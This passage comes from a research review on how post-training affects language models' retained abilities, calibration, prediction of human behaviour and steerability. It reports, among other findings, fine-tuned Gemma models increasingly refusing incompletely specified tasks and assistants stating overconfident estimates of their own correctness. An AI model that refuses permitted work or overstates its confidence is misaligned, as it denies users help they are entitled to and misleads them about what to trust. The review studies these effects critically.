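| Use of lists, tables and emojis | Default | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Following instructions | Execution | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Default behaviour changed most. Thede and colleagues count all of these changes as forgetting, although they acknowledge that some are trade-offs rather than damage. A lawyer may prefer a shorter answer without emojis, but probably not one that omits relevant content. Answers also became more uniform in length, which resembles the loss of variety that other researchers measured in content. The rate at which Gemma attempted incompletely specified tasks fell by 54.9%, as the models increasingly refused them.

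Some measures of ability fell sharply too. Llama's score on multilingual tests dropped by up to 29.4% after SFT. A large Qwen model's multilingual score fell by 16.4% after legal training, but its scores rose by 0.4% on a general knowledge benchmark and 0.7% on instruction following, so those two tests alone would not have revealed the loss.

DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT, averaging about 2.5% compared with 12.7%, and its forgetting stayed low when Thede and colleagues matched the training data. Running DPO after SFT also reversed some of the damage. Llama's shortfall in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of relevant content rose to 4.8% above the starting level. This recovery suggests that the abilities survived SFT, but the 126,000 preference pairs could instead have taught them again.

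### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, examined why some training methods damage old skills more than others by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, measured old skills on six unrelated benchmarks, and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics.

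Their explanation starts from the fact that a task usually has many correct solutions, some of them much closer than others to what the model already does. Take a question with two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. Suppose the original model gives A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. Two trained models could both reach 98% accuracy with very different distributions:

| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL divergence from the original |
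|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 bits |
| Keeps the original ratio of A to B | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0.83 bits |
| Learns B from examples | 1% | 97% | 2% | 4.39 bits |

(The original model is the first distribution in these divergences.)

In SFT, whoever writes the examples decides which correct answer the model learns. If every example gives B, the model changes a lot to reach an accuracy it could have reached with a small change. On-policy reinforcement learning instead draws the training answers from the model itself at every step. It can only reinforce answers the model already gives sometimes, so it tends to remove the wrong answer, C, and leave the balance between A and B roughly as it was. Any mixture of A and B earns the same reward, so the preference for a solution close to the original model comes from the sampling. Shenfeld and colleagues call this preference RL's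 Razor.

To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, the researchers built a small image classifier that had to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different output distributions could achieve perfect accuracy. They first trained the network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then on the digit task alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the network before and after the digit-only training, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting. Results from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. In the language models, the divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variance.

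A correlation could have some other cause, so they also changed the divergence deliberately. In the digit task, they calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original network's predictions. A network trained on these labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on the algorithm used to train it.

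Shenfeld and colleagues do not claim to fully explain why a model's change on one task predicts damage on others. Their reward treated all correct answers alike, unlike the reward in RLHF. InstructGPT's regressions appeared under on-policy training, so training on a model's own samples does not always prevent forgetting.

### How much depends on the settings

SFT may also have looked worse than it is because of how researchers tune it. They choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and a batch size, the number of examples used for each update. They usually keep the settings that score best on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that this practice can select a badly damaged model for a tiny improvement in that score.

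In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools. Using lower values for both settings lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but kept its average score on older skills 9.27 points higher. The tool-use test has 97 examples, so the 1.03-point drop is about one example. On chemistry questions, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could raise the score by 34.6 points while lowering the score on older skills by 1.4. Choosing the settings by chemistry score alone raised the chemistry score by another 2.2 points but lowered the score on older skills by another 7.1. In another experiment, well-tuned SFT taught a Llama model as much as reinforcement learning did, with essentially no forgetting.

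Questions from the US bar exam were an exception. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes its own answer and a copy of the model, given the example answer, guides each token. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the exam and SFT gained only 7.3. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore still has an advantage, but it depends on the task and is smaller than comparisons with poorly tuned SFT suggest.

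Joshi and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that on-policy training is what allows learning without forgetting. The results are less of a challenge to the account based on KL divergence, because a lower learning rate may be another way of staying close to the original model, and Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that SFT forgets little with the right labels. Joshi and colleagues also tested training loss and how far the parameters moved as warning signs, but neither separated the damaging runs from the harmless ones. They do not list KL divergence on the new task among the signals they tried, so its value as a warning remains untested in their setting.

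Their data also give weak evidence of suppression. Most of the losses occurred in tests where the model must write an answer, such as a program, a mathematical solution or a refusal, while scores on tests with fixed options stayed comparatively stable. The model may have kept its knowledge but become worse at producing a usable answer. However, the two sets of tests also cover different subjects, which could explain the difference instead. Joshi and colleagues suggest using multiple-choice versions of the written tests to find out which explanation is right.

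### Fast suppression and slow decay

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks directly at what remains inside a model after a behaviour has disappeared, which none of the experiments above do. Luo and colleagues used a synthetic grammar whose structure they knew completely. The grammar expands one symbol into two, then expands each of those in the same way, reaching 16 tokens after four levels. In the main experiment, each symbol could be expanded in six equivalent ways, much as a writer can choose among synonyms. Luo and colleagues pretrained a small network on this grammar and then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

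The deleted expansions' share of the network's output soon fell from half to nearly zero, but little changed inside the network. When Luo and colleagues replaced a kept expansion in the context with a deleted synonym, the internal representation stayed almost the same, and the network still predicted the next token well. These representations decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

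Suppression and decay have different causes, so they depend differently on the learning rate. Suppression comes from updates that keep pushing the parameters in one direction, so the distance they move grows with the learning rate times the number of steps. The slow decay of the representations comes from random variation between batches. These random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make suppression take three times as long and decay nine times as long, and the measured curves fit this prediction. A penalty that pulled the parameters back toward their pretrained values could preserve the representations without preventing the suppression.

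This would help explain why lower learning rates protect older skills, since they could produce the same change in behaviour with less random drift. But Joshi and colleagues found that parameter distance did not identify the damaging runs, which is evidence against such a simple explanation for large models.

Although the representations were intact, the behaviour was hard to restore. When Luo and colleagues began a sequence with deleted expansions, the network nearly always completed it with kept ones. Retraining on the full grammar worked better. When retrained after suppression but before decay, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. It was slower than a new network at the lowest level, because training first had to undo the suppression. This comparison used a single training run.

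The evidence from natural language is more limited. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then continued with English alone. French almost vanished from its output well before 100 steps. If bilingual training resumed at step 100, French returned almost at once. If it resumed at step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as much training as a model that had seen only English needed to learn French. Those 1,000 steps equal just 1% of the number of pretraining steps, so real loss can occur early when training excludes a skill completely. Two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed a similar separation between suppression and decay only in some cases. Luo and colleagues call this separation a general phenomenon of fine-tuning, but their results don't support so broad a claim, and they studied only supervised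 fine-tuning.

### What can distinguish loss from suppression

Scores before and after training can show that performance changed under a particular prompt, but not that the model lost a skill, however carefully researchers count individual answers. CapTrack's ability scores have the same limit, because any fixed test may not use the prompt that would work best. RL's Razor predicts how far such scores will fall, but its measure of divergence would be the same whether the old skills were lost or only suppressed.

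If a new prompt restores the score without changing the parameters, as a few examples largely did for Qwen2.5-Coder, the skill was suppressed. But prompting can't show that a skill was lost, because the skill may remain even if every prompt fails. The network trained on the synthetic grammar kept its representations even when the context did not bring back the deleted rules. Researchers can detect what remains by measuring representations directly, but they need to know what to look for, and the information is of little use to someone who can't get the network to use it in an answer.

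Retraining gives stronger evidence when the model is compared with one that never learned the skill. If it recovers the skill faster than the other model learns it, that suggests the skill was only suppressed, but slow recovery is harder to interpret because undoing suppression also takes time. The French experiment comes closest to showing real loss, since the model's representations had degraded and it relearned French hardly faster than a model that had never seen it. Neither Harmon and colleagues nor Thede and colleagues ran such a comparison on their much larger models, so the drops in score that remained after better prompting or further training could reflect either loss or suppression.

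## Predicting text and people

The reward for helpful answers doesn't depend on predicting other people's text or choices, so prediction is a likely place to find lost ability. It is also easy to measure, because researchers can compare a model's probabilities with what people wrote or did.

### Ordinary text

*Predicting vs. Acting*, from July 2024, is the first full account of the loss. Li and colleagues compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with assistants made from them by training on preferences. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

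They measured perplexity on nine collections of text. Three resembled pretraining data (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two contained news and papers published after the models' release, and four contained instructions or chats. The assistants predicted the text worse than their base models did, even on the chats. Conversations between real people contain plenty of text that a reward model would score poorly, which helps explain the result on chats.

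Li and colleagues then trained both the base models and the assistants further on text from the same collections, but the assistants still did not catch up. This could be due to either loss or suppression, and they leave the question open.

A model can also have high perplexity because it is overconfident, as in the fruit example, even if it ranks the possible next words sensibly. To check for this, the researchers ignored the probabilities and counted how many wrong tokens a model ranked above the right one on Lambada, which tests predicting a passage's last word. The count rose from 7.6 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 10.0 in its chat version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion-parameter pair. Post-training had therefore changed the order of the candidates as well as their probabilities. The larger chat model still ranked the right word first almost as often as its base model (66.5%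 against 67.6%), so most of its decline was on words that the base model also found hard. The prompt may explain some of the difference, since Askell and colleagues found that formatting strongly affected results on this test.

### Text the assistant writes itself

An assistant can predict its own text very well even if it predicts human text poorly. Li and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to the most likely next token. It was nearly 0.9 when an assistant continued its own text, but well below 0.7 for base models, both on human text and on their own. The assistants did not show this extreme confidence on human text, where they gave a non-negligible probability (above one in 100 million) to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

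Li and colleagues also drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They allowed the base models a narrower choice of tokens than the assistants, so that both produced a similar variety of short word sequences. The assistants still repeated long passages across answers. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of an assistant's answers to a prompt. The researchers then lined up the answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, the assistant gave nearly all its answers with the same long phrases in the same order and varied text in between. The base model's answers did not share such a sequence of phrases in the examples they charted.

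Li and colleagues call these repeated phrases anchor spans and interpret them as an implicit outline that helps the model write long, coherent answers. This interpretation is part of their argument that acting and predicting must conflict. They also trained a simple linear predictor of upcoming tokens on the internal states of the 7-billion-parameter models, and it was more accurate for the assistant than for the base model. This is weak evidence of planning, because the assistant's text is more predictable anyway. More informatively, the base model's states predicted the assistant's text better than the assistant's states predicted the base model's text, as one would expect if the assistant uses only part of the base model's range.

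### People in experiments

Predicting a person's choice is harder than predicting a web page, since people make mistakes, follow habits and differ from each other. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested such predictions with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything the participant saw, and every response in order. In one experiment, for example, people saw letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones.

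The model reads the transcript, and the researchers use negative log-likelihood to score only the probability it gives to each human response. They compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with post-trained versions, on participants set aside for testing. Nearly every post-trained model predicted people's responses worse than its base model did. The average effect size was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision.

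These effects are small. The measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the individual scores, and by convention 0.2 already counts as small. If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.11 would mean that the two models' scores overlapped by about 96%. A random score from the post-trained model would be worse than one from the base model 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1 in natural-log units, the post-trained model would give people's actual responses about 10% less probability on average.

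The loss is small but consistent across models, so a researcher who needs the best possible forecast of human responses has a reason to prefer the base model. Still, the averages suggest that an assistant keeps most of its ability to predict people. Binz and colleagues found a wider gap in newer Qwen generations, and larger effects in experiments on language and reasoning. They suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the shortcuts and biases that people show, though they did not test this directly.

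#### More than overconfidence

Sharper probabilities alone could produce such a result. Suppose 60% of participants choose gamble A over gamble B. A model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.97 bits per response, while one that gives it 97% has a much worse loss of 2.05 bits. Yet both models predict A and are right 60% of the time. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, accuracy would stay the same.

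Binz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy in the experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models were less accurate too. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because post-training also changes which response the model gives the highest probability. The ranking test on Lambada supports the same conclusion.

The chat format doesn't explain the gap either. The main results use plain transcripts for all models, and instruction-tuned models did worse when the researchers added the chat format those models had learned in post-training. Prompts can still matter a great deal in such studies. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares predictions before and after alignment in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games. With one prompt, the correlation with people's choices fell from 0.44 to 0.08 after alignment in the bargaining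 game but rose from 0.15 to 0.23 in the persuasion game. A comparison using only one game and one prompt could have shown that alignment made predictions either better or worse.

#### Participant profiles

Many researchers describe a person to the model, hoping it will answer as that person would. Binz and colleagues tried this by putting a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where available. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. It was equally negligible in base and instruction-tuned models, and in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

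The profiles may have added little because the model already had the transcripts. By the middle of a session, it has read dozens of the participant's choices, which probably predict the next one better than age does. A profile could be more useful when the model has no earlier responses from the participant. The result does show that a demographic description is a poor substitute for data on a particular person's behavior.

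### Groups that agree and groups that differ

Survey researchers usually want to know how a whole population will answer. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models predict this. It combines 20 datasets of human answers to questions on politics, moral dilemmas, personality, risky choices and general knowledge. The model receives a question and a description of a group, and must predict what share of the group chose each option.

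The score starts from the total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If people split 70/30 and the model predicts 60/40, the distance is 0.1. An even split would be 0.2 away, so the model has halved the error of a blind guess and scores 50 out of 100. A prediction of 100/0 is 0.3 away and scores −50. (The benchmark divides by the average error of the even split across a dataset, because on some questions that error is close to zero.)

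Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and became a loss once disagreement passed about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, which for a question with two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.94, but it describes averages over groups of questions, and single questions may vary far more.

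#### Two opposing effects

Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate two ways in which instruction tuning could affect the score. The indirect effect, which comes from tuning reducing the entropy of the model's predictions, lowered the score by 1.74 points. The direct effect, which covers everything else, raised it by 6.46 points, and they attribute this mainly to better instruction-following. The net gain was about 4.7 points.

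The split depends on how the researchers obtained the predictions. They used the probabilities of the answer letters for base models, but had instruction-tuned models state percentages in words because those models did much better that way. The direct effect therefore includes both the change of method and the change of training. It may plausibly reflect better instruction-following, but the analysis can't separate the effects of method and training.

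Base models may also do better on divisive questions partly because their predictions are close to an even split. Such a prediction is right about a divided population even if the model knows nothing about it. A model that always predicted an even split would average zero on a dataset, with positive scores on divisive questions and negative scores where people agree. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so base models' predictions were generally not much better than an even split. Hu and colleagues' results show clearly that instruction tuning makes predictions too narrow for divided groups, but they are weaker evidence that base models understand the disagreement.

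Instruction tuning produced a net gain on SimBench, whereas post-training nearly always made predictions worse on Psych-201. Whether post-training helps a model predict behaviour seems to depend on how much of the task is understanding the request. A Psych-201 transcript is a long document that a base model only has to continue, and it contains many examples of the behaviour to predict. SimBench gives no examples, so the model must work out the task from a description, which assistants are good at.

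Longer reasoning didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 45 models tested, scored 40.8 without a reasoning phase and 39.5 with one. Even the best models did worse than an even split across the possible answers on some datasets, including those on Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and the funniness of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that alignment makes such views hard to simulate. That is plausible for Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs, but the comparison did not include these assistants' base models.

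### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Assistants are much worse at simulating individual voters than at forecasting what percentage of a population will vote each way. A simulation of 1,000 voters needs 1,000 separate answers in the right proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant from 2024, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In 200 separate calls, it chose the first option every time. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to the other option, so it was using the percentages, but only to pick the likelier option.

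Raising the sampling temperature can't fix this. On some targets, the model's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. A 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2. Step-by-step instructions for drawing a random sample also failed, because they start with a random number, which the model can't produce. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

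The same model was nearly perfect when asked to write down the distribution in a single reply. Its average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for repeated sampling. However, the prompt already contained the target, so the model had to do little more than repeat it, which makes the contrast less impressive.

A test on real surveys is more convincing because the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the results of 100 public opinion questions. In one, the model answered each question as 100 invented people with different demographic profiles. In the other, it estimated the whole distribution of answers in one reply. The direct estimates differed from the real results by 0.22 on average, and the pooled answers of the invented people differed by 0.46. Using profiles of real survey respondents did no better than using invented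 ones.

In a smaller set of repeated calls, 57% of the combinations of profile and question produced the same answer all 50 times. Each profile consisted of six attributes, such as age, income and party. Real people who share all six still disagree, so this consistency would be reasonable only if each profile described one individual. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the profile from call to call reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

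#### The part played by post-training

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Jang and colleagues used open models to test whether post-training causes the failure. They asked each model to sample from five simple distributions and averaged the distance between its samples and the targets. The average distance rose between the base model and the assistant from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF, so the effect does not require RLHF. The base models were not reliable samplers either. All three failed on both uneven five-option targets, and the Llama base model did worse than its assistant on the 70/30 target.

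The error grew across OLMo 2's checkpoints. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO added about equal amounts, and reinforcement learning added much less. Because each stage built on the previous one, these increases don't measure what each method would do alone.

Two further experiments point to instruction training, rather than extra training in general, as the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extra pretraining on code, had a slightly lower distance than the ordinary base model (0.168 compared with 0.203). In the other experiment, Jang and colleagues took the difference between the parameters of a base model and its tuned version, and added different proportions of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all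 of it and 0.519 with 125%. They used the same prompt throughout, so its format can't explain the increase.

All the models in these comparisons had 7 or 8 billion parameters. At that size, the evidence that post-training makes sampling worse is strong. It is less clear how much a survey researcher would gain by switching to a base model, because the survey experiments did not include one.

### Confidence and correctness

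A model also implicitly predicts its own accuracy when it answers a question, since the probability it assigns to the answer can serve as its confidence that the answer is right. Base models are fairly well calibrated in this sense but assistants are not, a pattern known since GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the training or the chat format causes this. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each assistant answered once with a plain prompt, as its base model did, and once in its chat format.

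Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better on both. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
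|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Assistant, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Assistant, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but much less well calibrated. The chat format accounts for only about a sixth of the increase in calibration error. A user who relies on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check is therefore worse off with the post-trained model.

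A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models whether each of the four options was correct, one at a time. The smaller Gemma base model had a calibration error of only 0.02. But a model that gave every option a 25% chance would have an error of zero, because one option in four is correct, and a Brier score of 0.1875. The Gemma model's Brier score was 0.188, so it did no better than that. The first test has less of this problem, because the base models were right about two thirds of the time and had better Brier scores than the assistants.

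The assistants were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own rather than as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be correct, which improved calibration. But three of the four options in this test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all of them would have helped. The benefit may be smaller when a model chooses the answers itself and most of them are right.

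#### Causes and recovery

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to favour confident guessing, which explains why assistants seldom admit doubt in words. The reward arithmetic and narrow training examples described earlier are more direct causes of their extreme token probabilities.

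Multiple-choice tests don't closely resemble how people use assistants. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used questions with free-form answers and measured a model's confidence as the average probability of its answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families were all more overconfident than their base models. They also tested OLMo 2 checkpoints from several stages of post-training and found that every kind of training had made calibration worse.

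They then used the base model's probabilities to score the answers the assistant wrote. On TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo 2. On SQuAD, another set of questions, the error for Llama fell from 0.53 to 0.30, which is still a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

Running a second model takes extra computation, so Tan and colleagues also looked for the base model's confidence inside the assistant. They trained a linear map to estimate the base model's state from the assistant's final internal state, then passed the estimate through the base model's output layer. They did not need to know which answers were correct to train the map. On TriviaQA, it reduced the error to 0.04 for Llama, 0.14 for Qwen and 0.03 for OLMo 2, nearly as low as the base model's. The map also worked on questions outside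 its training data. It could hardly have learned how difficult those questions were, so the assistant's internal states must still contain most of the information needed for a calibrated answer. This suggests that assistant training suppressed at least this ability rather than removing it.

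## Taking other perspectives on request

The models that kept comparing time to a river were answering prompts that gave no reason to prefer one image over another, so they had to pick one. A narrow default does little harm if users can easily change it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe containing animal products when it knows nothing about the user. This is a reasonable guess, and the assistant fails only if it keeps suggesting such recipes after learning that the user is vegan.

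A test that uses only neutral prompts can detect default collapse but not steerability loss, in which the model responds less to instructions to take another perspective.

### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training that causes default collapse also causes steerability loss. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare countries' cultural values: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitiveness, long-term thinking and indulgence.

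Every dimension has two opposing poles, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, which gave 12 copies for each model and setting. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept 1,536 for testing. The test set included every question about work or family, so they could see whether the effects spread to new topics. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its results reflect a further round of post-training.

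They measured the default by asking each question without mentioning a perspective. They measured steerability by describing one pole in the prompt and telling the model to answer accordingly, then repeating this for the other pole. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions, so a model that always picks the same side scores zero. A recognition test also described each pole but asked which of the two answers expressed it, and the model again had to be right for both. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 on the test questions, before and after three passes through the SFT data.

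| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognizes the answer for either side | 76% | 11% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after the first 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The final results were nearly the same for work and family questions, so the training had changed how the models handled the underlying value, even on topics it did not cover.

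The loss was smaller when the models answered in their own words. Another language model rated how strongly these answers supported a given side, from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 was full support. The default rating moved from 4.0 to 6.1 toward the trained side. When the models were told to take the opposite side, their rating for that side fell from 6.3 to 5.1, still above neutral. A model that almost never chose the opposing option could therefore still argue for it, though less strongly. The 0.9% in the table overstates the loss for a user who wants written advice.

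The DPO experiments show that a model's default answers and its steerability can change separately. After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini almost always took the trained side by default at every value of β, the inverse weight of the KL penalty. But steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. A developer who checked only the default answers would have seen almost no difference between these two models, although the first could still serve users on both sides and the second mostly could not.

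The RLHF results were less clear. Llama 3.1 chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. Its multiple-choice steerability fell during training at every β, and faster at higher values. These scores are unreliable because the trained copies put on average no more than 41% of their probability on the two answer letters. In written answers, steerability fell with longer training but not with higher β. Copies trained at β = 10 ended at 4.3 on the seven-point scale, and those trained at β = 1,000 ended at 5.4. The evidence that a weaker KL penalty reduces steerability therefore comes mainly from DPO.

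Dierking and colleagues also used RLHF to test what happens when raters disagree. When 75% of the preference labels favoured the trained side, the default at β = 1,000 was as one-sided as with unanimous labels (93% and 92%). The dissenting quarter of the raters had almost no influence on the model, as the reward arithmetic would predict. When only 55% of the labels favoured the trained side, the model still favoured that side on 70% of questions. The other 30% are not good evidence that the minority view survived, because the reward models trained on these labels preferred the majority's answer on only about two thirds of the test questions. On many of the rest, RLHF probably pushed the model just as hard toward the minority's answer.

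### Inability or refusal

When a model is told to take the other side and doesn't, it may be unable to recognize which answer that side calls for, or it may recognize the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues designed the recognition test to separate these cases. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, so they conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the loss.

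They then tried to repair the Llama copies with further SFT on recognition questions alone, covering both poles. Recognition rose from 11% to 94% and steerability from 0.9% to 95%, although this training included no instructions to take a side. The copies still favored their trained side on 90% of neutral questions overall. Ten of the 12 did so on at least 92% of questions, but one did so on only 35%. In written answers, the repaired models followed instructions slightly better than the original had (6.6 compared with 6.3), but that comparison leaves out malformed answers, which made up most of one copy's output.

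The repair clearly worked, but the models may have been able to recognize the opposing view before it. Before training, Llama passed the steering test on 88% of questions but the recognition test on only 76%, so on at least 12% of questions it followed both views while failing the recognition test. Both tests also offered the same two answers, so a model that had learned to pick the trained answer whenever it appeared would fail both, even if it could recognize the opposing view. The models could still argue for the opposing side to some extent in their written answers, which supports this explanation.

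In a replication on political survey questions, Dierking and colleagues chose 719 questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans, and trained models toward one group's answers. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%, with the default still at 90%. So the repair worked here too, even though the original training had not reduced recognition.

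The repair may have worked partly because the models carried over what they learned from recognition to steering. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts for the two tasks have nearly the same wording. Recognition training also made the neglected answer correct half the time, which could break a habit of always choosing the trained one. Such a fast recovery fits the idea that the ability was suppressed better than the idea that it was lost, although a comparison with a model new to the task would make that conclusion firmer. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

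### Steering ordinary assistants by example

Developers normally train an assistant on a mix of tasks and values, not on one side of a single disagreement. This mix could preserve more steerability than the training in the one-sided experiments did. Sorensen and colleagues measured steerability in released assistants from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in their base models.

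The researchers steered the models mainly with examples. In one task, the prompt contained up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, and the model had to predict the next one. Across all such tasks, the assistants were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches. On eight ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, the assistants did better than their base models in eight of 24 comparisons and worse in two, so they had not become worse at using examples in general.

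Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma, from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. The probabilities changed much more. Gemma's average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which on the usual natural-log scale means the typical probability it gave to a person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Much of the decline in steerability on this task is therefore overconfidence, and a user who needs only the model's best guess would notice little of it.

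Sorensen and colleagues don't settle on a cause. They suggest, among other possibilities, that post-training gives models expectations too strong for examples to override. The one-sided experiments show that this can happen with explicit instructions, but not how often it happens in ordinary post-training.

Assistants are far better than base models when the prompt describes what the user wants and gives no examples. Sorensen and colleagues found that, on 22 tasks with many valid answers, assistants given only a description answered validly more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 20% for base models. On questions with a fixed set of permitted answers, the base models put about half of their probability on that set, while the assistants put more than 90% there. An assistant will therefore usually work better for someone who can describe the role or format they want, though a base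 model may work better if they can only show examples of a person's choices.

### Villains

Some roles conflict with an assistant's training even when the user describes them clearly. A fictional villain may have to lie, threaten and manipulate, which developers train assistants not to do. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with 800 fictional characters, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. They gave each model a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Language models then judged how well the dialogue fitted the profile.

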